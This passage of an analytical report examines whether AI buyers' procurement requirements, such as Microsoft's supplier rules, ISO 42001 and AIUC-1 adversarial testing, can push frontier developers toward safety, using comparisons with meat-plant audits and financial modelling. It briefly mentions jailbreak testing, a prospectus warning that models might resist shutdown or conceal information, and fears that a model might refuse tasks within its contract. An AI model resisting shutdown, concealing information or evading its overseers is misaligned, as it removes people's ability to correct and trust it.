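The successful buyers could also punish a supplier without much harm to themselves. AMS can reject one lot and buy another, and McDonald's could suspend a plant for 30 days because it had many others. Visa couldn't easily do without a major payment processor, and employers couldn't tell their staff to avoid the only hospital in town. Boudreau cites a study of the clothing company Gap that found a failed audit improved compliance when it came with a threat of fewer orders.

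Frequent checks by someone other than the supplier mattered too. Accord engineers returned every three to four months and confirmed each repair, whereas most card assessments happened once a year and Leapfrog's early scores came from the hospitals themselves. Cost affected how quickly suppliers changed more than whether they changed. Slaughter plants made cheap repairs within months, while Bangladeshi factories took years to make expensive ones.

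In most of these cases, the law was partly responsible for the change. Federal inspectors set a minimum for beef, foreign courts could enforce the Accord, and Congress paid for hospital software. James and colleagues conclude that strong support from the local government isn't essential, because the Accord made progress without much of it. The later court order shows that a hostile government can still take control away from the buyers.

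Four cases can't prove that these conditions cause success. Even if each of the table's five conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, so many explanations would fit. The cases are also famous. Buyers have presumably written many safety clauses that changed nothing and that no one studied, and including those would make purchasing look less effective.

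## What do large companies require of their AI suppliers today?

Microsoft buys AI as well as selling it, and it publishes the rules its suppliers must follow. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) describes a system that partly resembles the restaurant audits. Suppliers must show every year that they comply, those that provide AI need an outsider to confirm it, and Microsoft stops placing orders with those that fail. The main difference is that the restaurants' auditors counted what happened to animals, while Microsoft mostly asks for documents.

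### How Microsoft checks a supplier

Microsoft's SSPA programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle Microsoft's personal or confidential data or use AI systems in their work for it, according to the programme's web page (Microsoft's *SSPA*). The rules are in a separate document, the Supplier Data Protection Requirements. The version Microsoft (2026) released in March has 63 requirements, including a section of 13 on AI.

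Suppose a small firm wants to sell Microsoft a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their pensions:

1. The firm fills in an online profile and states that it supplies an AI system. Microsoft sends it the requirements that apply.
2. Someone with authority to sign for the firm attests that it meets them.
3. An outsider confirms that the firm complies with the AI section. The firm can hire an assessor to check this or submit a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.
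4. Microsoft gives the firm a status of Green or Red, and its purchasing tools check for Green before a deal can go ahead.

The supplier has 90 days to complete new tasks, and the programme's staff can't extend the attestation deadline. A supplier with Red status can't get new purchase orders for work the programme covers, and Microsoft may remove it from its supplier payment system. Suppliers repeat the process every year, and new ones can't start work until they have finished it.

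An automatic block is harder to get round than a manager's promise to be strict. A Microsoft team that badly wants the pension chatbot still can't order it while the supplier is Red. But a supplier turns Red mainly for missing a deadline or failing to provide evidence. A supplier whose documents are in order could stay Green even if its chatbot often gives wrong answers.

The choice of assessor is a weak point, because the supplier both picks and pays the assessor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. Microsoft sets minimum qualifications and publishes a list of preferred assessors, who have more to lose from a careless report but also compete for suppliers' business. *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates* (Sefchick, 2026), written for SC&H, a preferred assessor, explains the new rules on a page that also offers compliance in "60 days or less" at a competitive price.

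The supplier has to fix every problem the assessor finds before it submits the assessor's letter, but Microsoft can't tell from the letter how many problems the assessor found. Microsoft may also ask a supplier for the evidence behind its attestation. According to the guide, though, these spot checks apply only to suppliers that don't need an independent assessment, so they don't re-check the assessors' work the way the Gujarat researchers did.

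### Which AI firms the rules cover

The guide divides AI suppliers into publishers and deployers. A publisher develops, owns, manages or controls the AI system it provides, and the guide's examples include large language models and general-purpose AI models. As written, the rules therefore apply to a frontier developer that sells a model to Microsoft. A deployer installs, hosts or runs an AI system, which may be someone else's.

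Some developers do come under the programme. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, includes models from outside companies. A company must go through the programme before it can become a subprocessor, an outside firm that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Unlike the clinic with the transcription app, Microsoft has a contract with each of these companies.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

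Microsoft introduced its AI section in version 10 of the rules, which took effect on 23 September 2024, according to *Microsoft's SSPA Program Update* (2025) by Schellman, an auditing firm that carries out these assessments. The table compares version 10 (Microsoft, 2024) with version 12.

| | Version 10 (2024) | Version 12 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI requirements | 18 | 13 |
| Red teaming | Required, with weaknesses fixed before deployment | No longer required |
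| Groups who may get worse results | Supplier must disclose them | No longer required |
| Sensitive uses | ISO 42001 compulsory | No special certificate |
| Prohibited practices | No separate rule | Supplier must not use AI for them |

Part of the drop from 18 to 13 comes from removing repetition. For example, version 10 required suppliers twice to name who was responsible for AI, and Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) describes the changes mainly as consolidation. Dropping red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, is a bigger change because it was the AI section's most direct test of how a system behaves. The 2026 rules still define the term but no longer require the testing.

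Sefchick interprets this as a shift from one kind of test towards broader responsibility for how the system operates. Suppliers still have to assess risks and document their protections against known attacks, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. But they can document a protection without anyone having tried to break it.

The red-teaming rule may not have been well enforced anyway. Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024) compared all 18 requirements with ISO 42001 and found that only red teaming had no equivalent. A supplier could therefore attest that it did red teaming and submit a certificate from an auditor who had no specific duty to check that claim.

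This mattered most for sensitive uses, which Microsoft defined as those that could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) lists credit scoring, medical diagnosis and systems that could generate election disinformation as examples. Microsoft required suppliers of such systems to have ISO 42001, the certificate that didn't cover red teaming.

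Version 12 drops the special treatment, except for one leftover mention in the requirement about incidents. Suppliers of diagnostic tools can now choose between the same two kinds of assurance as suppliers of meeting summarisers.

The exemption for Microsoft's own products has also gone, although it covered only the use of AI products and wasn't limited to Microsoft's. Schellman reported in early 2025 that Copilot was "carved out" of the AI section. The April 2025 guide told suppliers to answer "no" to the AI question if they only used Copilot or another firm's AI that they didn't publish, unless that firm was their subcontractor.

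The 2026 guide omits the exemption, and deployers now need independent assurance too. It is less clear whether this requirement applies to a consultant who uses Copilot to tidy up a report for Microsoft. The consultant hardly fits the guide's definition of a deployer, but according to the programme's web page, the programme covers any supplier that uses AI in its work.

Microsoft issued three versions of these rules in about 18 months, which is faster than most legislatures could manage. Schellman was still describing version 12 as a pre-release on 17 March 2026, less than two weeks before it was due to take effect. But a company can remove safety tests as quickly as it adds them, and it needs no outside approval to do either.

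### What ISO 42001 certifies

ISO 42001 certification covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to control its AI. ISO, the international standards body, designed the standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products, so a frontier developer and a firm that only uses a chatbot can both be certified.

Under the standard, organisations set objectives, put controls in place, monitor how well these work and audit themselves. TÜV NORD, a certification body, says the standard doesn't specify how to design an individual AI system. An outside body checks these steps in two stages and returns periodically, according to DQS, another certification body. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) is meant to make the certifiers' own work competent and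 consistent.

A certificate is much stronger evidence than an attestation, but it is evidence about how the organisation is run rather than how well its product works. For example, if one certified firm's pension chatbot gives a wrong answer to 1 question in 20 and another's to 1 in 2,000, both firms could keep their certificates if they measure their errors, assign someone to deal with them and follow their own procedures.

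Good management can still prevent failures. A check on maintenance programmes might have caught the neglected stun guns that Grandin found in 1996, though not the slippery floor.

### Security questionnaires and AIUC-1

Many buyers already send software suppliers a security questionnaire. The security section of Microsoft's rules covers typical topics, including whether the supplier encrypts data, requires more than a password to log in and has tested its disaster recovery plans. It also requires suppliers to use voice and video to confirm that the person they interviewed is the one who turns up for work.

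These checks protect Microsoft's data, and an AI supplier that failed them would be dangerous to use. But even perfect security wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving false answers, such as citing a pension rule that doesn't exist.

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, adds tests of the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote it and also sells insurance for AI agents. The standard has 51 requirements across areas such as security, safety and reliability, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service. Auditors review the supplier's controls once a year, and technical tests take place at least quarterly.

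The British standards body BSI audits the supplier's policies and controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally approved to audit against the AIUC-1 standard, says an auditor has to look at the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent then faces thousands of adversarial prompts, designed to make it misbehave. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, adds that the tests check for invented answers and unsafe use of tools, and that the supplier deals with the weaknesses before certification.

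A test with thousands of prompts can find much rarer faults than a test with 100. If an agent misbehaves once in every 1,000 attacks, 100 prompts have only about a 10% chance of catching a failure, while 3,000 have about a 95% chance. These figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what real attackers would try. A buyer would also need to know how many failures an agent can have and still pass.

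The scheme's structure is also a concern. Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That should make them careful about failures that lead to claims, though not necessarily about harm that nobody insures.

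### Which of these checks measure outcomes

| Check | What the supplier has to show | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI section: management | Contract terms, a responsible person, risk assessments, plans for incidents | Input |
| Microsoft's AI section: failure log | Reported failures, invented answers and misuse, and what the supplier did about them | Partly outcome |
| Microsoft's AI section: performance | Accuracy and error rates for each intended use | Outcome |
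| Security questionnaire | Encryption, access controls, recovery plans | Input |
| ISO 42001 | Policies, risk processes, internal audits | Input |
| AIUC-1: controls audit | Policies, code, configuration, logs | Mostly input |
| AIUC-1: technical tests | The agent's responses to adversarial prompts | Outcome, in a test |

Only 3 of Microsoft's 13 AI requirements come close to outcome measures, and 2 of those require the same log of failures. A log is useful for finding faults but bad for comparing suppliers, because a better firm that encourages users to report invented answers will have a longer log than a firm that hides the button for reporting them.

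The third requires error rates, including how often the system raises a false alarm or misses something it should catch. This is the closest Microsoft gets to Grandin's scores. However, the supplier both measures the error rates and decides what range is acceptable. The average slaughter plant in 1996 missed about 10% of first shots, and with the same freedom it could have declared that rate acceptable.

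An overall error rate can also hide who gets the errors, and Microsoft no longer requires suppliers to disclose which groups may get worse results. A deployer may be unable to fix such a problem because it can't change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They used a system that predicts which students may not finish their courses, and tried six ways to make it fairer without changing the model, as if a vendor controlled it.

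The six methods moved errors between groups of students without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because they identified disadvantaged groups by their size. A fairness score could improve while advisers still overlooked some students who needed help. The study covers one college and simulated limits, but it shows why a buyer should ask for the errors behind a summary score.

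### What suppliers write when nobody checks

Microsoft doesn't publish its suppliers' answers, but many suppliers to American cities and states have made theirs public. They answer the 23 open questions on the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 fact sheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025 and draws on interviews with 19 people who worked for suppliers or public agencies.

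Two researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, and then settled their disagreements. The lowest score meant the supplier had disclosed little or no relevant information.

Suppliers were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed.

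The answers about performance were no better. In 21 of the 39 fact sheets, the supplier reported no results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave a number that the reader couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. No supplier that reported results had used a public dataset, so an agency couldn't easily compare products.

Some suppliers used the form to advertise. One claimed its product would "revolutionize government operations". Another answered the question about performance with the amount of time its product saved on writing reports. That is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how often the reports were wrong.

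The coalition publishes completed fact sheets in a searchable registry, so suppliers treat them partly as marketing. In the interviews, one supplier said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Suppliers also worried about legal risk and about helping competitors. The coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, so a supplier faces few consequences for a vague answer.

Some buyers didn't ask for technical detail. A city finance specialist said they cared about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming.

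The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, so a supplier with a poor fact sheet might have an excellent product but have withheld details for legal reasons. The suppliers interviewed had at most 200 employees, and a frontier developer might answer differently. A supplier may also tell Microsoft more in private than it would tell the public, particularly if an assessor will read the answers. Even so, the study suggests that a buyer may learn little if it asks for a number and accepts a written description instead.

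### How common these demands are

The best recent figures come from the public sector. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of suppliers use the GovAI fact sheet, according to Kuehnert and colleagues. The GovAI coalition has grown to more than 600 public organisations. Some make the fact sheet part of their procurement requirements, while others only use it to start a conversation, so not all of them would turn a supplier away.

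Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase make such demands, but both have unusually large compliance departments, so they are a poor guide to what an average company asks for. Sensiba reports that more than 250 security leaders from large companies back AIUC-1, although backing a standard is easier than refusing to buy from a supplier that hasn't met it.

Kuehnert and colleagues do describe one supplier that seems to have responded to a buyer. A city privacy specialist told them the firm gave honest, imperfect answers because it didn't expect the city to use them against it. The researchers say this openness let the two sides improve the system together over time. This suggests that a buyer may learn more from a supplier that isn't afraid of losing the contract. The slaughter plants improved after McDonald's made them afraid of losing theirs, but that may have worked because McDonald's auditors could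 count missed shots without the plants' help.

### Compared with the slaughter plant measures

If a slaughter plant had to follow Microsoft's AI section instead of the five measures, it would name a person responsible for stunning, write a maintenance plan and log reported missed shots. It would also measure its own miss rate and set its own limit for that rate. An outsider would then confirm that all of this was in place.

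| | Restaurant audits | Microsoft's AI section |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the critical limit | The buyer, using Grandin's limits | The supplier, for each use of its system |
| Who produces the figures | The buyer's auditor | The supplier |
| Who chooses the auditor | The buyer, at first | The supplier |
| What the buyer receives | A score on each measure | An attestation, plus a clean letter or a certificate |
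| What happens after a failure | Repairs, a second audit or delisting | Automatic block on new orders |

Microsoft's penalty is at least as firm as McDonald's was, so its programme is weaker mainly in what it measures. Unlike the restaurants' suppliers, Microsoft's sell very different things. A missed shot means the same at every beef plant, but a translation tool and a credit-scoring model fail in different ways. That is a good reason to use different measures for different products, but a weaker reason to let each supplier choose its own pass mark.

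AIUC-1 is closer to the restaurant audits because someone other than the supplier repeatedly tests the product, and the supplier has to deal with what they find. It probably makes some agents safer, since a supplier that fixes a weakness to get its certificate has changed how its agent behaves. But the accounts of this come from firms that sell the audits or hold the certificate.

None of this evidence shows that a buyer's demands made an AI model behave better. Suppliers have named responsible staff, written plans and obtained certificates, and some of this work has probably prevented failures. But none of these accounts includes a system's error rates before and after the requirement.

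## Do AI buyers have the power and the motive to change developers?

Microsoft blocks new orders to any supplier with Red status. That would quickly hurt a small firm that sells pension chatbots, but a frontier developer with thousands of large customers might hardly notice. Buyers therefore need to account for enough of a developer's revenue between them to make refusing their requirements expensive. They also need a reason to ask for safety, and they have less of one when a failure would mostly hurt other people.

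### When a supplier gives in

A supplier that cares only about profit will meet a procurement requirement when:

n × p × L > C

Here n is the number of buyers acting together, and p is the chance that they catch a supplier that doesn't comply. L is the profit the supplier loses for each buyer that leaves, and C is the cost of complying over the same period.

Suppose a group of buyers wants a developer to run a safety programme that costs $200 million a year. Each buyer brings the developer $20 million a year in profit, and an audit has a 20% chance of catching a developer that skips the programme. Skipping it would then cost the developer an expected 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million in lost profit per buyer. With 50 buyers, the expected loss would equal the cost of the programme, so more than 50 have to act together.

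A slaughter plant supplying McDonald's was in a very different position. A non-slip floor usually cost $3,000 at most. The table uses $1 million, also an invented figure, for the profit the plant would have lost if McDonald's had stopped buying from it.

| | Developer | Slaughter plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | $200 million | $3,000 |
| Profit lost per buyer | $20 million | $1 million |
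| Chance of getting caught | 20% | 20% |
| Expected loss per buyer | $4 million | $200,000 |
| Buyers needed | More than 50 | 1 |

With these numbers, the repair would have been worth making even if McDonald's had only a 1% chance of noticing the slippery floor.

Better audits can reduce the number of buyers needed. If the audit always caught a developer that skipped the programme, just over 10 buyers would be enough. But the developer also has to believe that the buyers will leave. If it thinks they would follow through only half the time, the number needed rises from 50 to 100. McDonald's showed its suppliers that it would follow through when it delisted a large plant in 1999.

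The condition is only a rough guide. Some managers comply because they think it's right, and others refuse on principle even when refusing costs them money. Meeting a requirement may also recover part of its cost, as gentler handling did by reducing bruising.

### What a customer is worth to a developer

The best figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and filed a prospectus in October 2026 so that it could sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives the company's mix of customers:

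| Customers | Number | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest | 5 | About 25% |
| All that spent at least $100,000 in a year | More than 11,900 | 74% |
| Everyone else | About 40 million | 26% |

The first row covers the first nine months of 2026 and the other two cover the 12 months to September.

The 11,900 large customers spent an average of $2.2 million each. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when it took in $16.28 billion. Each dollar of lost sales could therefore reduce its profit by up to about 85 cents. If the chance of detection is again 20%, about 540 average large customers would have to act together for the expected loss to exceed the cost of a $200 million programme. The real number would be higher, because a few giant customers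 raise the average and most spend less.

Those giant customers have far more power. The five largest spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months. On the same assumptions, the threat of losing just one of them would cost Anthropic about $280 million, more than the cost of the programme. If Anthropic lost only 50 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, it would take the threat of losing two of them to exceed the programme's cost.

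The largest customers used to matter even more. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reported from a leaked prospectus that two unnamed companies each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%. If developers keep adding customers this quickly, each buyer's share will shrink, so buyers who wait may have less influence.

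The hypothetical $200 million programme would cost Anthropic little more than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A developer of that size could easily afford more testing. Delay could cost much more. If a safety requirement held back a new model for a month and reduced Anthropic's sales that month by a tenth, the company would lose more than $500 million in revenue.

OpenAI probably depends less on corporate buyers than Anthropic does. InterCapital, an investment firm, estimated that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and said OpenAI's came mostly from consumers. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and they can't individually negotiate contracts with OpenAI.

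### How easily buyers can leave

Customers can leave Anthropic more easily than most McDonald's suppliers could have replaced McDonald's. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than it earned in the third quarter alone.

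Anthropic's own spending commitments are much harder to get out of. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company has committed about $895.4 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Sacra puts the part due within 12 months at $69.8 billion. A developer with fixed costs like these has good reason to worry about losing a large group of customers.

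Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra. The finance chief of Fireblocks, a digital-asset firm, told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on AI because a competitor might suddenly release something much better. Moving all of its work to another developer at once still costs a company money, because it has to retest its software with the new model.

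To enforce a safety rule, a buyer also needs an alternative supplier that can meet it. Meat buyers had alternatives because some slaughter plants could already meet Grandin's limits. If every frontier developer fails a requirement, the buyer must either give up the best models or drop the requirement.

Growth also protects a developer from pressure by buyers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, counting those that left or cut back. In such a year, a few dozen companies could leave over safety and the developer's revenue would not fall.

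A shortage of computing power has a similar effect. Anthropic has sometimes wanted more capacity than cloud companies would supply (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A developer with customers waiting can give a departing buyer's capacity to someone else. It may then lose almost no profit, which leaves the buyer with almost no power. Boycotts should work better when developers have spare capacity.

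Developers do make expensive concessions, though. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That single-quarter reduction is three times the cost of the hypothetical safety programme. Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may have caused some of the pressure. Market pressure can therefore change a developer's behaviour when customers care enough about something, as they plainly do about price.

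### Buyers that are also partners

The cloud companies have the most obvious power over Anthropic. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026, about $8 billion, came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). If Amazon required every model on its marketplace to pass a safety test, a developer whose model failed could lose thousands of customers.

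But these companies make money from Anthropic in several ways:

- They sell it computing power. Anthropic owes the three companies at least $269 billion for this, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.
- They collect a fee when customers buy its models through their marketplaces.
- They own part of it. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its stake in the first quarter of 2026 alone, Fortune (2026) reports.

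If Amazon delisted Claude, it would lose fees, risk driving away a major computing customer and reduce the value of its own shares. Visa had a similar problem with Heartland, the payment processor.

A large investor has reasons to care about safety, since a serious accident could destroy the value of its stake. It might also know more about the developer than an ordinary customer does. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, so they might write safety rules that suit their own models.

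Anthropic's cloud partners have little formal control as shareholders because they mostly hold non-voting stock, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the directors. A cloud company that wanted a safety test would therefore have to ask for it as a customer or supplier.

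OpenAI depends heavily on Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft already has a purchasing system that can automatically block a supplier, but it would have to be willing to use that system on OpenAI, which pays Microsoft more than $10 billion a year.

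### Why a company would pay for safety

Supporters of market governance argue that corporate customers already reward safety. Tomei and colleagues write that uncertainty about AI's risks is a major barrier to companies adopting it. For example, a bank may not buy a model if it can't tell how often the model invents answers. A developer that can show a low error rate wins a customer that its competitors can't win, so it has a commercial reason to make its model safer.

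Their formula for risk-adjusted value is E(X) − λσ(X), where λ is the buyer's dislike of risk. In the earlier example, the bank's λ was 0.5, so an audit that halved the variation in its returns was worth $1 million. Tomei and colleagues warn that λ tends to fall when there is hype about AI, and that companies may also underestimate how much their returns could vary. If hype lowered the bank's λ to 0.1, the same audit would be worth only $200,000, so buyers may be least careful when the technology is spreading fastest.

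Suppliers can also weaken a buyer's motive by promising to cover its losses. Some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep their sales up, according to Tomei and colleagues. A bank with such a promise has less reason to test the model, but the supplier has more reason to test it, as long as it can afford to pay and expects customers to make claims.

Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, but its growth is not clear evidence that buyers reward safety. In April 2026, it overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to data that Axios cites from Ramp, which provides payment cards to companies. Anthropic also had a head start in coding agents, however, and customers may simply have wanted the better coding tool. Sacra describes companies changing developers for reasons other than safety, including performance and price. In one case,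 Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

The larger problem is that a buyer that pays to reduce a risk everyone bears gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Suppose a $1 million audit would reduce the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage by one in 100,000. The audit would be worth $10 million to society on average, but only $1,000 to a bank that would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage.

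If a hundred such banks shared the cost, each would pay $10,000 for a benefit of $1,000. More than a thousand would have to join before each bank's benefit exceeded its share, and each would still do better by letting the others pay. Tomei and colleagues accept that E(X) normally excludes harm to others.

However, private and public risks overlap. According to Sacra, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information. A bank would not want an agent that hides a failed payment or keeps working after an employee tells it to stop. If buyers demand agents that report honestly and stop when told, developers may learn methods that also make more powerful systems easier to control.

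This overlap has limits. The bank needs the agent to behave well in its payments department, with its staff and software, but has little reason to check whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power grid. A developer could therefore meet every bank's requirements without making that attack any harder.

### Liability and insurance

The law could give buyers a motive by making them pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose a bank's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage to people who aren't its customers. Halving that chance would save the bank nothing if it weren't liable, but a fully liable bank would save $250,000 a year on average and would be willing to pay up to that much each year for a safer agent.

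It is still unclear who would have to pay. According to Franzen, Anthropic says it doesn't know when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, or whether contractual limits on liability would hold up. This could make a cautious buyer ask for more proof of safety. It could also lead the buyer and the developer to each assume that the other will pay.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst accidents. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its shareholders lose no more in a disaster that costs 100 times the company's value than in one that costs exactly that value.

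Insurance could turn uncertain liability into a yearly bill. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial building owners, whose premiums rose as natural disasters became more expensive. Some owners replaced their roofs and made other improvements to get a better price. Insurers could similarly charge less for a well-tested AI agent or refuse to cover an untested one. An insurer with 500 AI users among its clients could set the same condition for all of them without their having to organise.

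AI is harder to insure than roofs. An insurer can inspect a roof and has records of past storms, but it can't easily see why a model fails. Many of its clients may also use the same model. A storm in Florida usually doesn't damage buildings in Ohio, but a fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of companies on the same day.

There may be no insurer to set conditions for covering a catastrophe. Anthropic warns that "no single insurer" might be able to cover one, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Franzen reports a further warning that the damage could exceed what the whole insurance industry can pay. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but take their money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in more capital, but someone would have to define the disaster in advance, and the definition might not match the losses.

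Insurance therefore seems most useful for frequent, moderate failures such as wrong refunds and leaked data. Buyers already had some reason to prevent those.

### Public campaigns

The animal suffering caused by bad stunning was an externality for food companies, so hamburger profits gave them no reason to ask about animal welfare. McDonald's examined the issue only because the McLibel case forced it to. Outsiders can therefore give a buyer a motive it would not otherwise have.

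Later campaigns repeated this on a larger scale. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded many of them, counted about 3,000 animal welfare policies that advocates won from companies in ten years. Between 2015 and 2018, most of the largest American and European food retailers and restaurant chains promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Of the companies whose deadline had passed when Bollard wrote, 88% had kept the promise. Bollard's foundation had an interest in showing success, but the promises were fairly easy to check because a company either buys eggs from caged hens or doesn't.

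The campaigns usually paired an organisation that offered a company technical advice with another that threatened protests and bad publicity if the company refused. The protesters made refusing more damaging to the company, even though they bought nothing themselves.

Campaigners could try the same with AI by pressuring a well-known bank or supermarket that buys from a developer. Such companies depend on their public reputation and can switch suppliers. The pressure would give them a reason to ask for protection against risks that don't appear in their own accounts.

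AI developers may have more to lose by meeting campaigners' demands than food companies did by switching to cage-free eggs. A food company could work out what the switch would cost, and eggs were only one of its many ingredients. A frontier developer that delays a model may fear losing its lead for good, so a campaign would have to threaten it with a very large loss. But the same competition could help campaigners, because a developer in a close race may also fear losing even a few customers or researchers.

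The other difference is that "cage-free" is a clear demand. If campaigners ask a bank to buy only "responsible AI", the bank can agree without changing anything. The campaigners would need to name a test and the result needed to pass it.

### Models that never reach a customer

A procurement requirement takes effect when someone buys something. A developer can train a powerful model and use it only for its own work, such as writing code and designing the next model, so no customer signs a contract for it.

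A model that dramatically speeds up its developer's research could create serious risks before any buyer has a chance to test it. Rijo reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026 to say that it might "imminently" reach the point, as defined in its own safety policy, at which AI speeds up its research this much.

Strict procurement requirements could even make the problem slightly worse. If a model has to pass a difficult test before sale but not before internal use, its developer has one more reason to use it only internally.

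Buyers could respond by setting conditions for the whole company instead of the product. The Humane Slaughter Act of 1958 did this by covering all of a packer's plants. A bank could refuse to buy any model from a developer that doesn't let outsiders examine its internal models. The developer would still need the bank's business, because its sales help fund those internal models.

The bank's motive is the weak point. It has some reason to test the model that handles its payments, but less reason to test models it never uses, because those can hurt it only as they hurt everyone else.

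### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

The most dramatic use of buyer power over a frontier developer so far was the Pentagon's attempt to loosen Anthropic's rules. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion.

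Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national-security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

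The penalty came quickly, on 3 March, when Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The restrictions also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A buyer campaigning for more safety would increase n in the same way, by making many of its suppliers leave too.

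Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

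The Pentagon would say that it was asking for a reliable product. An army can't easily depend on software whose maker might disable it during an operation. But the developer's restrictions were meant to protect people outside the contract, such as Americans whom the government might watch. The buyer objected to those protections, as one would expect if buyers care mainly about what a product does for them.

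Other customers may also want fewer restrictions, though they rarely demand them so publicly. Fried reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. A developer can therefore lose a lot of money by enforcing its own rules. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from competitors using Claude's answers to train their own models, so the figure doesn't measure how many customers want help with something dangerous.

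Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand despite facing one of the strongest penalties any buyer can impose. The whole $200 million contract was worth less than four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, although losing contractors' business may have cost it more. By the third quarter, its quarterly revenue had more than tripled. A developer with fewer other customers might have accepted the new terms.

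## Can AI safety be scored by outcomes?

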